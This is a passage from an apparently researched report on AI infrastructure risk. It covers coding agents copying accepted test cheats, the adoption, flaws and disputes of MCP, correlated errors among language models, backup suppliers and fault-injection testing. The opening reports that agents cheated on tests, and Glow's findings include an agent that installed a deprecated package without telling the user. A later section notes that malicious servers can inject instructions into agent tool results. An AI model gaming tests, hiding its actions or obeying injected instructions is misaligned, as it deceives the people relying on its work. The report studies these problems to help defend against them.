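Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, and 82% did if the record showed it had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

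Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But the fresh agent lacks any useful knowledge the notes leave out.

Teams of coding agents that share their work in ordinary companies could behave the same way, because Vaid used released models and ordinary programming tools. But the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every problem had a test that honest code couldn't pass, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. To find the branching ratio for its own agents, a company has to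 measure it on their actual work.

Least privilege would not have prevented the cheating, because the agents used only the tools Vaid had given them, but it would limit the consequences. If an agent can submit code but can't release it, any cheat it copies from a teammate stays out of the product until somebody else approves the code.

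## Deciding whether to adopt a shared protocol

An AI agent needs a connector for each tool it uses, such as a calendar or a payment system. The connector is code that turns the agent's requests into a form the tool accepts. If every application and every tool works differently, M applications and N tools need up to M × N connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or about M + N in total. A company with 20 applications and 50 tools would need up to 1,000 connectors without a shared protocol and about 70 with one.

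The company also saves work later, because adding a 51st tool takes one new connector with the standard instead of up to 20. But few applications need every tool. If each of the 20 applications uses only three tools, the company needs only 60 separate connectors, and building them would take less work than adopting the standard.

A standard also changes how far faults spread. Suppose each connector has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. With 1,000 separate connectors, the company should expect ten faults, each affecting one application's use of one tool. With 70 standard connectors, it should expect fewer than one fault, but a fault in an application's connector affects its use of all 50 tools, and a fault in a tool's connector affects all 20 applications. Each pairing of an application with a tool now relies on two connectors, so on average about 20 of the 1,000 pairings are faulty,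 twice as many as before. To offset this, engineers would have to halve the fault rate, but for the same total effort they can spend 14 times as long checking each connector.

### Flaws in programs, libraries and protocols

A flaw may be in a single program, in a library (code that many programs reuse) or in the protocol's own rules. The table's last column assumes that whoever is responsible for the flaw repairs it and that 80% of each later group then adopts the repair.

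| Location of the flaw | Who may be affected | Who has to act | Users protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | That program's users | Its developers, then its users | 80% |
| A widely used library | Users of every program that runs the faulty code | The library's developers, then each program's developers, then users | 64% |
| The protocol's rules | Users of any software that follows the rules | The protocol's maintainers, then library developers, program developers and users | 51% |

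In October 2026, IBM published a bulletin about flaws in Langflow itself, a program for building AI agents. According to *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026), one of the two critical flaws remained because an earlier repair was incomplete. Companies that didn't run Langflow had nothing to fix. The Log4j flaw of 2021, by contrast, was in a library, so thousands of packages needed the repair.

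Fixing a protocol can take even longer, because both ends of a connection may have to change. If 70% of applications and 70% of tools adopt a new rule independently, only 49% of connections have it at both ends.

Separate programs can also contain the same mistake without sharing any code. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five organisations whose servers fetched web addresses supplied from outside without properly checking where they led. The five included Google, JPMorgan Chase and the French government's digital directorate. JPMorgan had copied its component from an AWS project that didn't have the flaw. Each organisation had to repair its own server.

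Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported all five, had predicted in May 2026 that unrelated teams would make this mistake, and he sees the cases as proof that the problem is structural. They are some evidence of that but not proof, because ordinary web software often has the same flaw and Mohiuddin was looking for it. Still, if the official libraries had included a safe way to fetch addresses, all five teams would have had a ready-made check.

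### How the Model Context Protocol works

The servers in those five cases follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications, and it often runs on the same computer as the application. The application gets a list of tools from the server and passes it to the AI model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

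According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, Anthropic originally designed MCP to connect a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, to a server on the same computer. The application starts the server by running a command stored in its settings.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google DeepMind followed, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use it. By July 2026 developers were downloading the official libraries more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

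### The dispute of April 2026

*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report OX Security published on 15 April 2026, argues that the official MCP libraries will run whatever command an application's settings contain when it starts a local server. If a product lets outsiders influence those settings, they may be able to run commands on its computers. OX did this on six live services. It also sent developers more than 30 reports, which led to at least ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalogue of software flaws.

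OX asked Anthropic to change the libraries so that they would start only programs declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list, but Anthropic declined. With either change, projects could have got the protection by updating the library.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "expected" and was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the settings. Anthropic also revised its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. VentureBeat notes that most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from OX, since Anthropic made no separate public statement. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two other popular libraries, also told OX that the behaviour was by design.

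Anthropic has a reasonable technical case against restricting the function in the library. The function exists to start local programs, and anyone who can edit an application's settings can normally run commands on that computer. A restriction could break the function or move the danger into the program it starts. OX's tests partly support this, because OX got around the allowlists in two products, Flowise and Upsonic.

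In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite also blames the applications rather than MCP itself. Every affected product that OX names starts servers and let outsiders influence what it started. Smimite helps develop an MCP server that can't have this flaw because it never starts other servers. Smimite still considers the finding serious because most people use MCP through applications like those OX names.

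OX replies that developers aren't security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them won't all discover and avoid the same danger. If 200 projects each have a 95% chance of handling the settings safely, about ten will get it wrong, and the chance that all 200 get it right is roughly one in 28,000.

The mistake is in the applications, but the library's defaults affect how many developers make it. The official libraries could block undeclared programs from starting unless a developer turned the restriction off. Some existing applications would stop working until their developers changed them, and some developers would turn the restriction off carelessly. But developers who had never considered the danger would have some protection.

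### What 150 million and 200,000 count

The 150 million in OX's report are downloads, and as with LiteLLM, there are fewer users than downloads. Many of those users also never let outsiders influence their settings.

OX estimated that "up to 200,000" instances, or running copies, were vulnerable. It extrapolated that figure from about 7,000 servers it had found that used this way of starting programs and had public internet addresses. Each of those servers is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence what the application starts.

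People stated the estimate less carefully as they repeated it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* lists "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum. VentureBeat explains the extrapolation but ends by saying OX "documented" 200,000 servers. The six services on which OX ran commands as a test are confirmed cases, but neither the download count nor the estimate measures how many systems were compromised.

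### Changes to the rules

The 2026 dispute concerned the libraries, but the protocol's own rules have had gaps too. At launch, MCP had no rules for authorisation, which determines who may use a server and what they may do. The maintainers added a general framework in March 2025, and in June they required each access token to name the service it was for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for other services (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Servers built in the first year may still follow the older rules.

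The version released on 28 July 2026, 20 months after launch, partly fixed another weakness, which let an application mistake one login service for another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that login services should identify themselves in their replies and that applications must check the name if it is there. Applications don't yet have to reject replies without a name, because that would cut off login services that haven't updated, but the maintainers plan to require them to do so in a later version.

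The same release removed sessions. Previously, a company running several copies of a server had to send each user back to the same copy or keep session records in a store that all the copies shared. Now each request contains everything a server needs to interpret it, so any copy can respond and the protocol no longer requires the shared store.

The revision also gave developers more to check. A server can now send information to an application and receive it back later, so the server's developers have to verify that nobody altered it in between. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a warning about this from the network company Akamai. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) likewise argues that the release moves security work from the protocol to developers. So although the revision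 removed some flaws from the protocol's rules, it made certain mistakes in individual programs more likely.

*Key Changes* lists nothing about how applications start local programs, so the release didn't resolve OX's complaint.

In November 2025, Model Context Protocol also adopted a formal governance structure and set maintenance standards for its official libraries. Since July 2026, the maintainers have had to wait at least twelve months after marking a feature as deprecated (not for use in new software) before removing it. A new rule also can't become final until there is a test for whether software follows it. According to the maintainers, developers had ten weeks to try the finished text before the July release.

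### Benefits and costs of sharing a protocol

A popular protocol gets more outside scrutiny than one company's private connectors. Between April and June 2026, OX, Mohiuddin, Akamai and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all published criticism of MCP or its use. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes gaps in the protocol that need attention before anyone uses it in security-critical systems. But attackers also study popular protocols, and scrutiny doesn't guarantee that flaws get fixed, as OX found.

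Official libraries let many developers benefit from one fix. According to Model Context Protocol, all four main libraries supported the new rules on the day of the July release. Developers who had written their own code had to make the changes themselves. Library users still had some work to do. For example, Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes replacing a component that the new version had made unnecessary.

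Because a standard makes connections easier to build, companies tend to build more of them, and each one gives attackers another possible way in. Dhamsania cites a test by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, in which attacks on an agent connected to five MCP servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. Without the success rate for one server, we can't tell how much the other four added to the risk. But extra servers plausibly do add risk, because a malicious server can put instructions in its responses that affect how the agent uses its other tools.

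Once many people depend on a protocol, its maintainers find it hard to remove anything. MCP's maintainers deprecated an early method of connecting to remote servers in March 2025, but it was still part of the protocol in July 2026 and will remain for at least another year. Maintainers can remove features faster if they accept that existing software will break, as MCP's did when they removed sessions. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes how that change forced advertising companies to rebuild servers based on the old design.

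Software can stay in use long after its developers abandon it. In May 2025, the maintainers archived a set of example MCP servers and stopped repairing them. People and programs have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*). The security company Glow found four serious flaws in these servers, and the maintainers confirmed that they wouldn't fix the flaws.

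AI coding agents are part of the reason. Glow examined sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, and in 98% of them the agent had apparently taken the name from its training data. One agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice and installed the package anyway without telling the user. Because every session involved a deprecated server, the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose one. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

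### Interoperability as a remedy for concentration

A shared protocol can make it easier to change suppliers. If the company with 50 tools replaces one of its AI applications, it may need 50 new connectors without a shared protocol but only one with it, which the new application may already include. The company still has to test whether the new application uses the tools well.

After the outages of November 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026). It argues that the internet can become resilient only if governments use antitrust law and interoperability requirements to reduce its reliance on a few cloud companies. Interoperability means that different suppliers' products can work together. If customers could leave a large supplier more easily, more of them might choose a smaller one, and each outage would then affect fewer people.

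E-mail shows why interoperability may not be enough to contain an outage. Its protocols are open, so anyone can run a mail server and users of different suppliers can write to one another. Yet so many organisations had chosen Microsoft that its outage disrupted work in dozens of countries. *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not* (Komaitis, 2026) uses the outage as an example of dependence on a few providers. An open protocol lets customers leave, but moving years of messages and thousands of logins is still expensive, and customers who start to move during an outage are probably too late to avoid the disruption.

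Nottingham's *RFC 9518* (December 2023) argues that standards bodies can do little to prevent many forms of centralisation, but can still help to reduce it. Internet standards are published as RFCs, but this one is only informational. It also discusses how centralisation can be beneficial, so the aim isn't to eliminate every large supplier.

Mir's combination of interoperability and antitrust law therefore makes more sense than interoperability alone. Antitrust law, unlike a protocol, can address a supplier that uses its size to keep customers. But if a law specifies the interface in detail, fixing a flaw in the interface may require changing the law. A law that only required some open, documented interface would leave engineers free to improve it.

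### A decision procedure

A company can use these steps to decide whether to adopt a protocol, and most of them also apply to people designing one.

1. Count the connectors that the company would really need with and without the standard. The answer needn't be the same for every tool. A company might use MCP for calendars and documents but write a separate, carefully reviewed connector for payments.
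2. Standardise only the interface, meaning the messages that pass between programs. Each team can then choose its own software and suppliers, so a flaw in one team's choice doesn't have to affect the others.
3. Keep the required core small, because every implementation has to include it. MCP's maintainers put a system for long-running tasks into the core as an experiment in November 2025, found in use that it needed redesigning, and moved it to an optional extension the following July. Developers who had built on the first version had to change their software.
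4. Make risky functions optional and turn them off by default. An application that only contacts remote servers, for example, doesn't need the code that starts local programs, and can't suffer from a flaw in code it doesn't contain.
5. Support at least two implementations that different teams have written, and run the same tests on both. This protects against flaws in one implementation, though different teams can still make the same mistakes, as the next section explains. It doesn't protect against flaws in the rules.
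6. Plan upgrades before adopting the protocol. Somebody has to follow changes to the rules, test new versions before release and decide how long the old and new versions will run side by side. The company should also ask how quickly the maintainers can withdraw a dangerous feature, because a year's notice is useful for ordinary changes but too long for an urgent one.
7. Plan how to stop using the protocol or any part of it. The company needs a list of every server it runs, including those that AI agents have installed, and a way to block retired packages. It should try replacing one connector before it depends on 70.

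## Using different suppliers, implementations and models as backups

A company that standardises only the interface between programs can still run different software on each side of it. Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued for more varied software in September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. Their paper, *CyberInsecurity*, called Windows a monoculture, a population of systems that all run the same software and so share its faults. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them at once. The paper urged governments to treat this as a security risk and encourage alternatives.

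Critics replied that variety costs money and divides expertise. A company with two operating systems has to test and patch both, and a team of ten engineers may have only five who know each system well. The second system also has its own flaws, which give attackers more ways in. And variety in one layer doesn't help when the flaw is in another. Log4j ran on both Windows and Linux, so a company that used both could still have had the same faulty package on every server.

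### Breaking one variant or all of them

Suppose a company runs its servers on two operating systems. At any time, each system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that attackers know about and the company hasn't fixed. The flaws are independent. The table shows the chance that attackers can reach their goal.

| Attackers' goal | One operating system | Two operating systems |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a customer list that every server holds | 10% | 19% |
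| Stop a service that either kind of server can run alone | 10% | 1% |

If each system independently has a 10% chance of a flaw, attackers have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of being able to steal the list, because a flaw in either system is enough. They have a 1% chance (0.1²) of being able to stop the service, because that requires flaws in both. If a worm infects every machine it can, adding a second system makes an outbreak almost twice as likely but usually halves its size, so the average number of infected machines stays the same.

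Using different systems therefore helps keep services running, but it makes secrets harder to protect. The company could run its public website on both systems and keep the customer list on only one. As with cells, the two groups of servers need separate passwords.

### Two suppliers that are each down 1% of the time

The same arithmetic applies to outages. Suppose two AI suppliers are each down 1% of the time. A company that uses only one of them has no service for about 88 hours a year. If the company switches to the second when the first is down, and the two fail independently, it has no service 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

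Now suppose that both suppliers, like the clinic's two services, depend on one data centre, which causes half of each supplier's downtime. Both are then down together about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, which is fifty times as long as with independent suppliers. The backup still halves the time without service. If an hour without service costs $2,000, this backup saves about $87,000 a year, while an independent one would save about $173,000.

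These figures apply only if the company always manages to switch. The table also includes a case in which one attempt in ten fails and the company has to wait for the first supplier to recover.

| Time without service in a year | Switching always works | One switch in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Half of each supplier's downtime shared | 44 hours | 48 hours |

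If the suppliers are independent, failed switches cause most of the remaining downtime, so the company should focus on practising the switch. Practice makes little difference when the suppliers have a large shared dependency, and the company would do better to find a different second supplier. Customers who kept Grok as a backup for Claude may have been closer to the bottom row on 3 September 2026.

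A backup can also cause an outage. On 13 November 2026, a failure at Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, affected more than 10,000 companies. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes the failure to an unintended connection between Workday's live databases and its disaster recovery environment, the standby systems meant to take over if the main ones fail.

### Programs that different people wrote

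In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people, with no common code, fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the students had made nearly the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

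Separate versions still helped a lot in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although this result is sometimes taken to mean that they are a waste of money. The majority answer from three of the 27 programs, picked at random, is wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenth of the average program's rate. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been wrong on about one in a million, so the reduction was far smaller than a designer who assumed independence would have predicted. The programs were small and written by students, so neither ratio is likely to hold exactly elsewhere.

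### Mistakes that AI models share

AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models have more in common than the 27 programs did. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
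|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparing models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random guessing, which is a low baseline because question writers often include a tempting wrong answer that people also choose. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and size. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

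Two models on the Helm leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who chose the two models for variety would have got almost none, and would have had to test both on the same questions to find out.

Most of those models are now old, but tests from 2026 suggest the same thing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, while a statistical model based on how often each pair failed together had predicted 2.3%. Measuring correlation only between pairs of models can therefore underestimate how often they all fail together. But the 5.2% comes from only 17 of 330 questions,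 and the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a provider and 0.46 across providers. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Switching to another company's model therefore made errors only slightly more independent.

Using models from different families as backups may protect even less than the correlations between their errors suggest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models that anyone can download. It used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated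 as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The correlation formula from the section on estimating reach shows why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A less accurate model from an unrelated family can easily be the worse choice, so a company choosing a second model should look at its accuracy first.

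Taking a vote among many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, often because they reported a contradiction where the answer key had none.

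Models' errors are most correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o and by versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The study also used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

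All of these results come from test questions with known answers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that evidence from deployed systems is limited. A company can't estimate its own risk from a leaderboard, because its customers' requests may be easier than the test questions, or hard in ways that cause every model to fail.

The harm from shared mistakes also depends on what the second model is for. If it only fills in when the first model is offline, a mistake that both would make does no extra harm, because the first would have made it anyway. But if the second model checks the first one's answers, it will miss the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade other models gave less accurate ones better marks than they deserved, because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

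A company that uses one model to check another should test both on a few hundred of its own past cases and count the cases that both get wrong. It should also use some checks that don't involve a language model, such as running the code or looking up the account balance.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Giving everyone the most accurate model can make their decisions worse overall. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2021 for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking.

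In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. For the algorithm, the figures are 60%, 20% and 20%.

| | Firm A hires the excellent candidate | Firm B does | One of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
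| Both use recruiters | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their recruiters. When the shared algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas with separate recruiters the second firm often hires the candidate the first one passed over.

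The result holds only if the firms compete for the same candidates and a firm that chooses second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first firm's. The algorithm also has to be only moderately better than the recruiters. In this example, if the algorithm ranked the excellent candidate first more than 62.5% of the time, with the rest split evenly between second and last, the firms would do better by sharing it.

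Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. Firms using AI did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than models chosen at random. Accuracy mattered more than variety in both this simulation and the tests by Gorbett and colleagues.

Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, Kim and colleagues found that about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been wrong for the job, since all 20 firms were filling the same position.

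### The grounding of US flights in November 2026

Variety can itself cause a failure when the different parts have to work together. On 13 November 2026, a technical problem led the Federal Aviation Administration to stop takeoffs across the United States, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the stop lasted about five hours and that the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

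The FAA had been replacing Cisco routers about 20 years old with Juniper equipment, so its network contained both. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, blamed "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one line. The incompatibility set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account the next day, reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). An L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and L3Harris tried again on 13 November. A fault in the main fibre line kept the new equipment from accepting its settings, but the technician didn't know about the fault and forced the change through. The resulting cascade of signals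 on the backup copper line shut down the network.

Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes Bedford as blaming a "bad installation and a bad configuration" and a design flaw that appeared only when three things went wrong together. HPE says its device isn't a router and worked as L3Harris had configured it. HPE also says the software change L3Harris has requested is for another manufacturer's router. Cisco has declined to comment.

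These accounts can all be true, because the incompatibility may be the design flaw that Bedford meant. But L3Harris has an obvious reason to emphasise the equipment over its own technician's work, and it doesn't mention the forced change in its statement. Variety was probably one of several causes. The government says 68 similar installations had caused no trouble. That record fits a fault that needs an unusual combination of events, but it would also fit a failure rate as high as 4%.

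A company with two AI suppliers needs only one of them to work. The FAA's two kinds of equipment were parts of one network, so both had to work and be compatible with each other. Each added type creates more combinations to test, from one mixed pair with two types to ten with five.

The FAA could hardly have avoided the mixture of routers, since replacing them all on the same day would have been riskier. The incident is more useful as a lesson about isolation, because one site in Arkansas could send about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds into a national network, and a change to the main line could disturb the backup. Limiting each site's connection attempts might have kept the failure local.

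The FAA had already had trouble with backup lines in Dallas. An American Airlines executive quoted in CBS Texas' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* (2025) said two cut fibre cables had affected both the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked.

### Choosing and maintaining a backup

A second supplier is only one kind of backup, and often not the best one.

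| Backup | What it is | Usual time to switch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active second supplier | Handles some of the work every day | Seconds | The company pays for and maintains two systems |
| Cold spare | A second system that is set up but idle | Minutes to hours | It may have stopped working without anyone noticing |
| Simpler fallback | Fixed rules or saved answers | Seconds | It can do only part of the work |
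| Manual work | Staff do the job by hand | Minutes to hours | It is slow, and people forget how |

The right backup depends on how soon an outage would cause harm. A company whose AI agent pays bills can usually wait a day, so having staff pay them by hand is enough. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages can't wait, and may want an active second supplier as well as a rule that sends every message to a nurse if both fail. The advantage of simple rules over a second AI model is that they can run on the company's own computers and share almost nothing with the first supplier.

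A backup plan that relies on manual work needs a realistic estimate of how fast people can do it. During the Dallas outage, the FAA had another way to release flights from their gates, but the airline executive called it extremely slow. If an agent handles 1,000 requests an hour and the staff can handle 50, somebody has to decide beforehand which 50 matter most.

A backup supplier also needs the company's data. If customer records exist only in the first supplier's system, the second can't use them, so the company should keep its own copy in a format that both can read. Some data can't be moved between suppliers. For example, many AI search tools store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and one model's embeddings don't work with another model. A company that wants to switch quickly has to build a second set in advance and keep it updated. Two suppliers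 then hold its customers' data, and an attacker can steal it by breaching either one.

A backup AI model will behave differently from the main one, even with identical instructions. It may format its answers in a way the company's software can't read, refuse requests that the main model accepted, or use tools more freely. Instructions that staff have refined for months on one model may work badly on another. The company should test the backup on past requests and correct the instructions before it needs to switch. It should repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model. After a switch, the company should keep the same limits on an agent's spending and permissions, because staff will have less experience of how the new model fails.

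Capacity is harder to test, because a backup supplier faces its real load only when other customers switch to it too. Suppose three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of the market. If the largest fails and its customers move to the other two in proportion to their size, each gets 2.5 times its normal load. Neither is likely to keep that much spare capacity, so some customers will have requests rejected even though their backup works. A company can pay to reserve capacity, or plan to send only its most important requests to the backup.

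The company's own account with the second supplier may also have a usage limit. If that supplier normally gets 10% of the company's requests, switching everything to it multiplies its share by ten, whereas with an even split the share only doubles. An even split is more expensive if one supplier charges more, and gives worse results if one is less accurate, but customer requests then continually test both.

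A cold spare gets no such tests unless somebody arranges them. Suppose it has a 2% chance each month of breaking unnoticed, for example because a password expires or the supplier retires a model. If the company tests it once a year and fixes any faults, the spare has an 11% chance, on average, of being broken when it is needed. Monthly tests cut that to about 1%. A proper test sends real work to the spare for an hour or so at a quiet time, with the first supplier ready to take over again.

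The test should include switching back. Customers will have changed addresses and placed orders while the backup was running, and the first system will have no record of this. If the company simply turns the first system back on, it can lose those changes or carry out the same order twice.

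## Checking that containment works

An isolation boundary, like a cold spare, may turn out to be broken when a company needs it. To test a boundary, engineers break something on one side and check whether users on the other side notice. This is called fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it as a regular experiment on a live system.

1. Use the dependency map to predict which users the fault will affect, and write the prediction down. Without a written prediction, almost any result can look like what everyone expected.
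2. Choose a fault that is easy to undo, and decide how many affected users would be too many.
3. Try it in a test system, then on a few live users, then on the whole cell, while enough staff are at work to deal with surprises.
4. Measure the share of users affected on both sides of the boundary.
5. Undo the fault when the time runs out or the measurements pass the limit.
6. Correct the map, repair what went wrong and run the test again.

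### A prediction of 10% and a result of 35%

Suppose the invoicing company from the section on cells blocks all traffic to cell 4. Each of its ten cells holds a tenth of the customer accounts, so engineers predict that 10% of users will have failed requests. They plan to stop after ten minutes, or earlier if the figure passes 15%. The figure passes 15% after two minutes, so they unblock the cell, but the queues take another four minutes to clear. By then 35% of users have had at least one failed request.

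The engineers sort the affected users into four groups, counting each user once.

| Affected users | Share of all users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users in cell 4 | 16% | Account records |
| Users elsewhere who sent invoices to customers in cell 4 | 6% | The failed requests name accounts in cell 4 |
| Users elsewhere whose requests the router dropped | 9% | Errors began a minute later, at similar rates in all nine cells |
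| Users elsewhere with unrelated errors | 4% | The same share had errors at that time the day before |

The first row comes from a mistake in the prediction. The engineers had counted accounts rather than users, and cell 4 contains several large firms with many users each. The second row comes from a dependency between cells, which the company can reduce by saving invoices and delivering them later. The last row is unrelated to the test, so the fault itself affected 31% of users.

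The third row is the most worrying because programs in cell 4 kept retrying and overloaded the router that every cell shares. In a longer outage or at a busier time of day, the same problem could have affected everyone. Limiting retries should fix it, and the company should then predict 16% for the next test, or less if it moves some of the large firms first.

The harm exceeded the 15% limit because the system took time to recover. The company could have started by blocking a tenth of the users in cell 4, but their retries might have been too few to overload the router. A small test is safer, but it can miss faults that appear only under heavy load, such as the one behind Microsoft's e-mail outage.

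### What fault injection finds and misses

Netflix made the practice well known in 2011, when it described Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its servers at random during working hours. Netflix later rehearsed losing an entire AWS region. When a real failure hit AWS's Northern Virginia region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief drop in service there and credited the rehearsals. This is Netflix's own account, and nobody knows how the company would have fared without the rehearsals.

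In a 2014 study, Ding Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data, including 48 catastrophic ones that affected most or all users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so engineers testing without that knowledge would probably catch fewer.

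Combinations of faults are much harder to cover. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs that could fail together, and testing one pair each working day would take about 20 years. Both Microsoft's outage and the grounding of US flights in November 2026 needed at least three conditions at once, and 100 components have 161,700 groups of three. At Netflix in 2016, Peter Alvaro and colleagues narrowed down what to test by using records of successful requests to work out which combinations could matter. About 200 experiments were enough for a part of Netflix that involved roughly 100 services. But a method like this can't find a dependency that the records don't show.

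Engineers also tend to test failures in which a component stops completely. Slow or wrong answers can do more damage, as when AWS's Support Center accepted invalid account data and shut out customers. Switching off a cell doesn't test its defences against attackers either. To test those, the company has to give a tester the passwords from cell 4 and see what else those passwords open.

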